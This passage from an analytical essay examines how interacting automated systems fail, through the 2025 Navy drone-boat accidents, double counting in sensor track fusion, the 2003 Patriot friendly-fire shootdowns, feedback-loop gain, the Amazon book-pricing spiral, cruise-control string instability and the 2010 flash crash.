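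The pair can also behave in a way that neither manufacturer chose. Suppose munition A acts on its own label, while munition B attacks only if both label the vehicle a tank. A's label then determines whether there is an attack, and B's affects only whether a second warhead follows. If A labels the vehicle a tank and B does not, A attacks alone. In Wallin's story, the two munitions must disable the target completely. A lone attack might damage a real tank without stopping it, or kill a friendly crew even though B labeled their vehicle correctly.

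Governments may also want different rules. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* warns that if allies' autonomous systems follow visibly different national rules, an opponent could probe the alliance to learn where it hesitates. This is a prediction, but the calculation for the two munitions supports its premise. Two allies could agree on every fact about a vehicle and still program different responses because they accept different risks to their own troops or to civilians.

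### How crews avoid such conflicts

Two pilots who disagree about a vehicle can describe what they see, make another pass, or follow a procedure they learned in training. Autonomous systems cannot rely on informal coordination, according to CNAS's announcement of Wallin's report (CNAS, 2025). Their makers have to program them in advance to coordinate, even with machines from other vendors. Existing technical standards mainly cover how machines communicate, and Wallin wants behavioural standards as well.

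Wallin sorts conflicts between autonomous systems into two classes. He thinks both differ in some respects from conflicts between crewed machines. He also places systems on a continuum by how interoperable they are. This makes sense because two boats may exchange positions well and still have no agreed rule about which gives way.

Wallin's argument sensibly covers autonomous systems with or without AI, since a spacing rule can conflict with another rule whether an engineer wrote it or a program learned it from data. He draws his framework from examples in the US military, which can show where coordination is difficult. But the two munitions are fictional, so they don't show how often autonomous weapons conflict. Two accidents with US Navy drone boats, both within three months of the report's publication in May 2025, offer more direct evidence.

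### The capsizing of June 2025

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a Navy test. The unmanned boat sped up, passed the support boat and capsized it. The captain went into the water but later declined medical attention. The Navy preliminarily found that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the unmanned boat's engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

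Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026) gives a much fuller account. The unmanned boats were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARCs, which BlackSea Technologies builds. The Navy was testing them with control software from two companies, L3Harris and Anduril. As a precaution, the boats were to leave harbour with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. But an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a boat running L3Harris's software a message that disabled the safety lock on its autonomy mode.

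In that mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres from all other objects, but a line still tied it to the towboat. It repeatedly sped up and slowed down, crossing back and forth in front of the towboat, whose captain could not take control of the drone boat. After the towboat capsized, the drone boat turned and sped towards it. The captain of another towboat steered between them, and a third towboat pulled the man out of the water about three minutes after the drone boat first moved.

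If the tow line was, say, 20 metres long, the drone boat could never get 80 metres from the towboat. It would speed away, slow down when it reached the end of the line, then try another direction with the same result. This fits the weaving and changes of speed that Manson describes. A line pulling sideways can also roll a small boat over, which may be how the towboat capsized. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) instead reports that the drone boat hit the towboat.

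Even without the line, the drone boat may have been unable to satisfy the spacing rule in the harbour, because moving away from one nearby boat could have brought it closer to another. This would have been a good reason to leave the software off until the boats were well out at sea.

The 80-metre rule does not easily explain why the boat then headed for the capsized towboat, since under that rule the boat should have steered away. The line may have swung the boat round, or the software may have been steering away from something on the other side. Manson writes that the reason is still unclear.

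There is good evidence that someone sent the message by mistake. Manson attributes this finding to a safety investigation, and it fits the Navy's earlier statement about an inadvertent command. How the message set the boat moving is less clear. Disabling a lock allows a boat to enter autonomy mode but doesn't itself put it there, and Manson writes only that the mode had "somehow turned on". In August 2025, a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this accident and the July one stemmed from human error combined with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. Such a breakdown might explain how the mode came on, but the report of these breakdowns rests on one anonymous source. L3Harris has said that the operator was not its employee and that it stands behind the safety of its product.

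An operator's error started the accident, and the design made that error dangerous, as in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003. One remote message could remove the lock, and nobody on the towboat could stop the drone boat.

If the spacing rule caused the weaving that followed, the weaving was an interaction effect between the rule and the tow line. A GARC that keeps its distance in open water is working properly, and towing an inactive GARC is normally safe. But a person was steering the towboat, so the accident involved a conflict between an automated rule and a physical constraint, not between two automated systems.

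The fixes mostly addressed the operator's error. According to Manson, the boats received a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. These changes make it less likely that someone will switch on autonomy mode by accident, but they would not resolve the conflict if someone switched it on deliberately while the boat was still under tow.

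### The collision of July 2025

The July accident involved two unmanned boats, which makes it more like Wallin's case, but much less is public about its cause. Reuters reported that one boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, built the boats. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and two of its sources verified them, so there is little doubt about the collision itself.

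The Maritime Executive judged from the boats' appearance that a BlackSea GARC had hit a stalled Saronic Corsair, and asked both companies for confirmation. It also observed that the moving boat hit a wave and rose out of the water just before the impact, then seemed to continue on its course. The wave may explain why the boat went over the other's deck, but not why it was heading for the other boat.

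Whether the collision was an interaction effect depends on why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one, which neither the Navy nor the companies have explained publicly. That it involved two boats is not enough, since every collision involves at least two objects. The moving boat's sensors may have missed a grey hull among the waves. That would be a fault in one boat, and testers could find it by sending the boat towards an empty hull at anchor. Or a person may have been steering, since the GARC can also run by remote control, in which case the cause would be operator error.

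It could also have been an interaction effect. Suppose a boat is travelling at 15 metres a second towards a point 150 metres ahead, which it will reach in ten seconds. A second boat is crossing that point now at 10 metres a second and reporting its position and speed by radio. The first boat's software calculates that the second boat will be 100 metres clear by then, so it holds its course. Then the second boat's software fails, and the boat stops moving and reporting. If the first boat's software keeps relying on the last report, it will predict a clear path until the boats collide.

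Both boats in this example could have passed their own tests. The approaching boat avoids any boat that reports its position, and the crossing boat stops when its software fails, which is often the safe thing to do. But the approaching boat's designers assumed that reports would keep coming, and the crossing boat's reports ended when it stalled. The designers would have had reason to expect a stall, because many drone boats had stopped at once in an exercise that May.

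The public reports contain no evidence that this happened in July. Testers could distinguish between the explanations by repeating the encounter. If the moving boat also hits an anchored dummy hull, it has a fault of its own. If it avoids the dummy but hits a boat that stalls while crossing its path, the designs of the two boats are probably incompatible.

Obeying the 80-metre spacing rule could have caused the trouble in June, but the same rule should have made the moving boat turn away long before the July collision. Either the rule was not in force, or the software detected the stalled boat too late or not at all.

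The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired the technology for the tests, later paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The June accident alone could have prompted the pause, so it does not show that L3Harris's software caused the collision. The Pentagon did not respond to questions about the cause. The anonymous source's explanation, a mixture of software failures and human error, does not settle the cause either, because it fits an undetected hull, a remote operator's mistake and a lost position report equally well.

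So far, the only well-supported software failure in the July accident is the one that left a boat stalled, and we don't yet know whether the collision was an interaction effect. The answer matters beyond the test programme because BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025, and the Pentagon has since confirmed using them on patrol in the conflict with Iran, according to SOFX's *U.S. Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats for Patrols in Iran Conflict, Pentagon Confirms*.

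## How errors spread through shared data

A network can mislead people even when every message arrives on time, because several messages that agree may all come from one measurement. If that measurement is wrong, each repetition makes the mistake look better supported.

### Track fusion and double counting

Every sensor makes errors, so a networked force usually combines several sensors' estimates of one object into a single estimate, which engineers call track fusion. Each estimate comes with a stated error, usually a standard deviation *s*, and the fusion software gives more weight to estimates with smaller stated errors. If *k* sensors have the same standard deviation and err independently, the software can average their estimates. Some err to the left and others to the right, so their errors partly cancel. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, falls from *s*² to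 *s*²/*k*. With 25 independent radars that each have a standard deviation of 100 metres, the average has a standard deviation of 100/√25, or 20 metres.

Now suppose only one radar can see the object. It sends its report to a ship, a command post and a drone unit, which forward it to others, and the fusion software at the coastal base receives 25 copies. If the software treats them as independent, a mistake called double counting, it applies the same formula and calculates an error of 20 metres. But all 25 copies contain the same error, so their average is just the original report, and the real error is still 100 metres.

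The false precision affects what the force does next. An interceptor's seeker might cover a circle with a radius of 120 metres around the reported position. If the error were 20 metres in each horizontal direction, the target would almost always be inside the circle. With the real error of 100 metres, it is outside 49 per cent of the time.

Double counting also makes a mistake harder to correct. Suppose a second radar, independent of the first and also accurate to 100 metres, places the object 200 metres further north. The best estimate is halfway between the two, so the software should move the track 100 metres. But the software treats the existing track as accurate to 20 metres, so it gives the new report only 1/26 of the weight and moves the track less than 8 metres.

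A more accurate radar can even make the picture worse. A radar with an error of 20 metres might place an aircraft 100 metres from its existing track. That difference is unremarkable if the track's stated error is 100 metres, but it is 3.5 times the expected difference if the stated error is also 20 metres. The software may then treat the two positions as separate objects and create a second track for the same aircraft.

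Even two systems can produce this effect if they keep exchanging results. Suppose two command posts start with the same estimate, which has a standard error of 100 metres, and each repeatedly combines its own estimate with the other's as if the two were independent. Each exchange halves the calculated variance. After five exchanges, both posts report a standard error of 18 metres, although no sensor has taken another measurement.

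Software can discard duplicates if every report carries a tag that identifies the original measurement. This becomes difficult when a system in the middle combines several reports and forwards only the result. The receiver may already have some of those measurements but not others, and it can't separate them in the combined result.

### Covariance intersection

The standard remedy when nobody knows how far two estimates depend on each other is covariance intersection. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be two estimates of an object's position, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ their covariance matrices. These are tables that state how large the errors are in each direction and how errors in different directions vary together. The method combines them as follows:

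*P*⁻¹ = ω*P*₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)*P*₂⁻¹

*x* = *P*(ω*P*₁⁻¹*x*₁ + (1 − ω)*P*₂⁻¹*x*₂)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that minimizes the combined error *P*. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds *P*₁⁻¹ and *P*₂⁻¹. Covariance intersection takes their weighted average instead, so repeating a report adds no precision. If the two estimates are copies, *P* equals *P*₁ whatever the weight, and 25 copies of the 100-metre report still give a stated error of 100 metres. If neither input understates its error, the combined estimate doesn't either, however strongly the inputs depend on each other.

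Covariance intersection is less precise than ordinary fusion when the estimates really are independent. With 25 independent radars, each with an error of 100 metres, it would still give a combined error of 100 metres, while ordinary fusion would correctly give 20.

Covariance intersection loses less accuracy when sensors have different strengths. Suppose one radar measures north–south position to 20 metres but east–west position only to 200, and a second radar, viewing the object from the side, does the reverse. If their errors are independent, ordinary fusion is accurate to about 20 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights is accurate to 28 metres. This modest loss of accuracy protects against double counting, and the combined estimate is still far better than either radar's alone.

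Covariance intersection assumes that there is an object to locate and that each sensor reports its error accurately. It cannot correct a track that interference has created where no object exists. The formula also does not apply to labels such as "friendly" and "hostile", although these can be double counted too.

### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose the classifier at the coastal base labels a track "attack drone" with a score of 0.7, and the battle-management software launches an interceptor only at 0.9 or above. The base shares the track with a nearby ship, but the message format has no field for the score, so the ship receives only the label. The ship's radar is following the same object, so its software copies the label onto its own track and sends that track back to the base. A command post does the same.

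The base now has three tracks of one object, all with the same label, but the only evidence of what the object is remains the classifier's original guess. Suppose that, starting from even odds, a score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7 to 3 that the object is an attack drone. If the software counts the ship's label as a second, independent piece of evidence of the same quality, the odds rise to 49 to 9, a probability of 84 per cent. If it also counts the command post's label, they rise to 343 to 27, or 93 per cent, and the software launches.

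The message has to show where the label came from as well as its score. If only a field for the score were added, the ship would return a score of 0.7, and the base could still count it as a second opinion.

Organisations can lose information about uncertainty in the same way. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, examined the history of the Patriot air-defence system after its two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) explains that a series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. But operators' training and procedures did not include this information, and crews went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

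The reliability of a missile label also depends on the ratio of missiles to aircraft in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software recognised every missile and mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false missile labels and nine correct ones. Nearly a third of its missile labels would then be wrong, and a crew that saw only the label would have no way to know this.

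### The British Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, puts the shootdown at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, when it was still 22 March in Britain. Scharre's date of 24 March appears to be wrong.

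The Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent from about 18,000 feet. The aircraft's flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's display showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The criteria were very broad because they covered many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

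The battery also interrogated the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which an aircraft's equipment automatically identifies the aircraft in reply to a radio signal. The Tornado did not reply. Ground crew had found its encrypted IFF (Mode 4) working before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

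The software already used a lack of reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the missing reply was not independent evidence for the label, though it may have seemed to confirm it. Anyone who treated the two as separate evidence was counting the same equipment failure twice.

All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. However, if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have replied even if the battery had loaded the codes.

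The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This may have contributed to its difficulty in getting the Mode 1 codes, and it left the crew without the wider picture of friendly aircraft. The inquiry considered it likely that a better picture would have improved the crew's chances of recognising a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

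The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired in self-defence under the rules then in force. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

American and British investigators emphasised different causes. US Central Command said that the failure of the Tornado's IFF led the Patriot to misidentify it, and that the crew followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Royal Air Force inquiry agreed on both points but listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot: its classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, its IFF procedures and the battery's isolation. The longer list is more convincing because an aircraft that doesn't respond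 to IFF must still meet the criteria for a missile before the software classifies it as one, and the criteria were broad enough for an aircraft to meet them easily.

### The US Navy F/A-18

Ten days later, two Navy F/A-18s were flying past Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. US Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes a clear example of a network reinforcing a mistake.

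A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command post called the Information Coordination Center, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. The reports appeared to corroborate one another, and according to the summary, operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The center ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

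The three sites that agreed did not have three independent pieces of evidence. The first battery had alerted the command post to the supposed missile, and the second battery was the same type of system as the first. Suppose each battery mistakes a jet for a missile once in 1,000 encounters. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in a million encounters. If the second battery repeated half of the first's mistakes, both would be wrong once in 2,000 encounters, 500 times as often. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence of a missile than if their mistakes were independent.

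Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account, though like Scharre he describes a false missile track caused by interference and a switch from standby to ready that made a battery in automatic mode fire. He adds that the standby rule was meant to give commanders a second look before the system fired. The tactical director at the battalion command post meant only to prepare, but the order, "Bring your launchers to ready", removed that second look.

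Hawley also suggests why the missile hit the jet, which investigators could not explain, according to Scharre. The Patriot's PAC-3 missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected position of its target. In Hawley's own reading, the seeker detected no ballistic missile there but detected the F/A-18. This explanation is consistent with a missile fired at a false track.

The two accounts conflict. In Central Command's version, operators mistook a real aircraft for a missile and the command post ordered a launch. In Hawley's, the operators thought there was a missile when there was none, and an order to get ready accidentally caused the launch. Hawley's own 2007 report says that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes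 of such incidents.

The sources also seem to disagree about blame. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Both may be true, since senior officers do not have to follow a board's recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

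### False tracks from neighbouring radars

The F/A-18 case was one of many in which Patriot crews saw missiles that did not exist. Robert Riggs, a reporter for the Texas television station KTVT, found that false tracks appeared on Patriot radars hundreds of times before and during the invasion of Iraq. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) reports that crews used faulty mobile phones to try to check these tracks with other batteries, often without success. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that Patriots also fired at false targets in the 1991 Gulf War. It counts at least 60 other false alarms, which may have made Scud missile attacks seem more frequent than they were.

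Theodore Postol, a physicist and weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed how neighbouring radars could create false tracks. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to reach an object and return. If two similar radars operate in the same mode, one may receive an aircraft's echo of the other's pulse and process it as an echo of its own. It then calculates the distance from the wrong starting time and shows a "ghost" where there is no aircraft. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* gives the distance error as half the sum of *c*d*t* and d*R*, where *c* is the speed of light, d*t* is the time between the two pulses and d*R* is the difference in the distances they travel.

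Small timing differences have large effects because light travels 300 metres in a microsecond. A gap of ten microseconds between the pulses would put the ghost about 1.5 kilometres from the aircraft. If the gap then changed by five microseconds every second, the ghost would appear to move at 750 metres a second relative to the aircraft, so a jet's echo could produce a track with the speed of a missile.

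Postol calls this a guess in his title, and there is no public proof that it happened on 2 April. But this explanation would partly reconcile the two accounts of the F/A-18, because the ghost begins with an echo from a real aircraft. A second Patriot radar would also be a poor check on the first, because its presence could cause the false track.

False tracks remained a concern long after the war. In 2016, an upgrade to the Patriot's hardware and software was meant to reduce them and improve how the system identified friendly aircraft, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

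### When missing links cause the error

Systems can also have too few connections, as the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado did. The Defense Science Board found that the communication links between Patriot, AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships, and the ability to match tracks from their different sensors, were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that the systems routinely did both. It said a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

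An Army briefing in July 2003 reached a similar conclusion. It called for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). It also warned that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at keeping track of friendly and enemy aircraft. A better data link alone would not restore that skill.

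The Army's remedies included more networking. *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (U.S. Army, 2004) lists satellite radio links between battalions and higher headquarters, and software that better classifies objects and matches tracks. Linking radars can also extend the range at which a battery can track targets. In an August 2019 test, DOT&E reported, operators used two networked Sentinel radars to build a combined track of a mock cruise missile beyond the range of the Patriot's own radar.

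A more recent shootdown shows that identification and communication links still fail. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at American jets near the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It destroyed one F/A-18F and narrowly missed another, but no one was killed or seriously injured, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Link 16, the network that connects the ships and jets, had suffered regular outages for weeks beforehand. The IFF system had also failed repeatedly, and the strike group had done little about it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

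Better links might not have prevented the shootdown. In its summary, the U.S. Navy blames too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, weak cohesion across the group, and a failure of people aboard the cruiser to challenge and support one another. Still, a crew with unreliable IFF and an intermittent network has fewer ways to discover its mistake.

A link between systems can make an error more or less likely, depending largely on whether it brings new evidence. Suppose a Patriot crew, relying on its software, believes there is a 90 per cent chance that a track is a missile, or odds of 9 to 1. If another system only repeats the software's label, the odds should not change, but a crew that counts the repeated label as independent evidence would raise them to 81 to 1.

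Now suppose the crew can call an air controller who knows which aircraft are due home. The controller correctly identifies a friendly aircraft nine times in ten and wrongly calls a missile friendly one time in a hundred. If the controller reports a friendly aircraft, the probability that the track is a missile falls from 90 per cent to about 9 per cent.

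## Feedback loops between machines

The coastal base's label gained apparent support as it circulated in a feedback loop. Launches, speeds, radio power and prices can grow in a similar way when machines react to one another. Whether a disturbance grows or dies out depends mainly on the loop gain and on how long each reaction takes to arrive. The loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies the disturbance.

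### Loop gain

The simplest model of a loop is:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *g* · *x*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the size of the disturbance after *t* trips round the loop, and *g* is the loop gain. After *t* trips, the disturbance is *g*^*t* times its original size. If it starts at 100, it develops as follows:

| Loop gain | Size after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 trips | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 | Dies out |
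| 1.2 | 100, 120, 144, 173, 207 | Grows |
| −0.5 | 100, −50, 25, −12.5, 6.25 | Swings back and forth, and dies out |
| −1.2 | 100, −120, 144, −173, 207 | Swings back and forth, and grows |

At a gain of exactly 1, the disturbance stays the same size, and at −1 it alternates between 100 and −100 indefinitely. The model works only while the disturbance is fairly small, because every real loop eventually reaches a limit, such as an empty magazine or a transmitter's maximum power.

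The runaway launches at the coastal base fit this model. At the error rate assumed earlier, the classifier labels 40 per cent of interceptors as attack drones. If the software launches one interceptor at every track with that label, each launch causes 0.4 further launches on average, so the loop gain is 0.4. One real drone leads to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … launches, or about 1.7 in total, which is wasteful but tolerable.

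If a commander worried about misses orders two interceptors for every target, the gain doubles to 0.8, and one real drone leads to ten launches on average. With three per target, the gain is 1.2, and launches tend to multiply until the base runs out of interceptors. The classifier's error rate is the same in all three cases. The gain is that rate multiplied by the number of interceptors per target, and different offices may set the two numbers.

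Even the worst of these settings could pass a quick test. With three interceptors per target, the classifier has a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) of labelling all three correctly, in which case the loop stops at once and nobody sees anything unusual.

Negative gains arise when corrections overshoot. Suppose a command post divides patrol drones between a northern and a southern sector. If the north has six too many, the post sends six south, which corrects the imbalance in one step. Then the force adds a second command post with the same software, which watches the same drones. Each post sends six south, leaving the north six short, and then each sends six back. The gain is now −1, and the drones fly back and forth until their batteries run low. With a third post the gain is −2, so a surplus of six becomes a shortage of 12, then a surplus of 24.

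### When corrections arrive late

Delay can also make a loop unstable, even if the strength of every reaction stays the same, because a late correction responds to a situation that no longer exists.

Suppose a gust pushes a drone 10 metres to the right of its route. Every second, a computer on the ground corrects 80 per cent of the drone's reported offset. If the reports are up to date, the offset shrinks to 2 metres after one second and 0.4 metres after two.

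If a video feed slows the radio link, as in the earlier example, the reports may become two seconds old. The computer then does nothing for two seconds after the gust, because the reports still show the drone on its route. It moves the drone 8 metres left in each of the next three seconds, although the first correction nearly returns it to its route. Six seconds after the gust the drone is nearly 16 metres to the left, four seconds later it is more than 21 metres to the right, and the swings keep growing.

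If the computer corrects a share *k* of an offset that it measured *d* steps earlier, the model becomes:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

The disturbance dies out only if *k* is positive and smaller than 2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2)). With no delay, the computer must correct less than 200 per cent of the offset. The limit falls to 100 per cent with a delay of one step, 62 per cent with two steps, and 45 per cent with three.

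The 80 per cent correction was therefore safe with reports delayed by one second but not by two. A 30 per cent correction would still work with the two-second delay. The drone would overshoot by less than 3 metres and settle, but it would take longer to return to its route.

### Two pricing programs on Amazon

In 2011, a biology laboratory trying to buy a textbook came across a real pair of pricing programs with a loop gain above one. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that used copies of the out-of-print *The Making of a Fly* cost as little as $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

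Two established sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering the new copies. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and a few hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, doubling them roughly every three rounds. Ten rounds took bordeebook's price from about $2.2 million, when the laboratory first saw it, to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

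Eisen inferred these rules from the prices, without seeing either program. His inference is very strong because the pattern continued exactly for the next week. He is less certain about the sellers' reasons. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin.

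Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price, so no test of one program against a fixed price would have found the spiral. The spiral required a particular pair of rules. Two copies of profnath's rule would have produced a slow, ordinary price war, with the price falling by about 0.3 per cent a round.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, apparently because someone had noticed. But resetting a price does not change the loop gain, so the spiral would have restarted unless one of the sellers also changed its pricing rule. The price would take about 41 rounds to climb from $134.97 to the $2.2 million at which it was first seen. If the original spiral started from a similar price, the two programs had been raising it for about six weeks before a customer drew attention to it.

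### Lines of vehicles

Disturbances can also grow without returning to where they began. In a line of vehicles, each follower reacts to the one ahead, so a change of speed passes down the line, and each follower can enlarge or shrink it. Engineers call the line string stable if the change shrinks along the way and string unstable if it can grow. If each follower amplifies the change by 5 per cent and the leader slows by 10 kilometres an hour, the first follower slows by 10.5 and the twentieth by about 26.5 (10 × 1.05^20).

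Each follower also has its own feedback loop, since its speed affects the gap it measures. This loop can be stable even when the line is unstable. A driver testing one car behind another would feel it settle smoothly after each change and probably not notice the extra 5 per cent.

Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a gap behind the car ahead, is a good test of this on real machines. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car drove at set speeds and made planned changes, such as a five-second dip from 55 to 49 miles an hour. The test car followed with its cruise control on, and satellite receivers recorded both cars' speeds and positions.

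The manufacturers' software was a black box, so the researchers fitted an equation to each car's behaviour:

acceleration = *k*₁[*s*(*t* − τ) − η − *hv*(*t*)] + *k*₂[*u*(*t* − τ) − *v*(*t*)]

Here *s* is the gap to the car ahead, *u* is that car's speed and *v* is the follower's speed. The cruise control adjusts the follower's speed to keep a gap of η metres plus the distance the follower travels in *h* seconds. The numbers *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how strongly it reacts to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed, and τ is the delay before it reacts.

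All seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance a driver could select. The fitted delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. Some of the real delays may have been longer, because the fitting method capped delays at one second and three of the fourteen results were within 0.01 seconds of that cap.

Every one of these cars would have amplified some disturbances even with instant sensors, because they reacted too weakly for the gaps they kept. If τ is zero, this equation gives a string-stable line only when *k*₁*h*² + 2*k*₂*h* is at least 2, and the fitted values give between 0.3 and 0.9. A car that brakes gently at first lets the gap shrink, and it must then drop below the leader's speed to open the gap again. These cars needed firmer reactions, so designers can't fix every loop with the gentler correction that the drone with old position reports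 needed.

Gunter and colleagues then tested a longer line on the road. Seven identical cars, with cruise control set to the shortest following distance, drove at 50 miles an hour behind a computer-controlled leader, which braked quickly to 44. Each car slowed more than the one ahead. The last fell below 25 miles an hour, where its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The initial drop of 6 miles an hour had grown to at least 25, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car.

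The equation had predicted a smaller slowdown, in which the last car's cruise control would have stayed on. Two-car tests had therefore correctly shown that the line was unstable but underestimated how unstable it was. This is useful evidence about testing in pairs, though it comes from one model of car. The conclusion about the other six models depends on the equation.

Whether a string-unstable line causes trouble also depends on its length and on the disturbance. In simulations of the seven models, the cruise control on one mid-size SUV at its shortest setting could not stay on in lines of more than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback's could stay on in lines of up to fifteen. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) reported an earlier test of a 2015 electric car, which was also string unstable, although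 moderately long lines of such cars could still damp some disturbances. Gain often depends on how quickly the leader's speed changes, so a line may absorb a brief tap on the brakes but amplify a slower change.

The researchers did not compare the automated cars with human drivers, who also cause traffic jams without any outside cause, so these tests do not show that the automated cars were worse. The researchers also note that engineers have designed string-stable cruise control, and that other teams achieved string stability in experiments by letting cars exchange data. Keeping a fixed distance at all speeds is known to produce unstable lines of vehicles. This matters for a column of drone trucks or boats, because "stay 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead" is an obvious rule for a designer to write.

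### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre compares accidents involving autonomous weapons with a stock-market crash that had far more participants than a line of cars. Within minutes, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, on the day. It recovered much of the loss almost as quickly.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares. Traders had been nervous all day because of the Greek debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect its investments against a fall in share prices.

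The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and rarely hold contracts for long. Other firms bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time to profit from any difference between the two prices. Their trades spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

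High-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought. From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. Then, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders mostly passed the same contracts back and forth. They traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

The selling program could not distinguish this trading from real demand, because its rule counted only volume. This created a loop in which its sales led to trading among other programs, which led to more sales. If each contract sold led to *h* contracts of trading in total, the loop gain was 0.09*h*, which exceeds one only if *h* is above 11. The rapid trading at 2:45 makes such a value conceivable for a few seconds, but these totals don't show how much of that trading the program's sales caused.

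By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. By then the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

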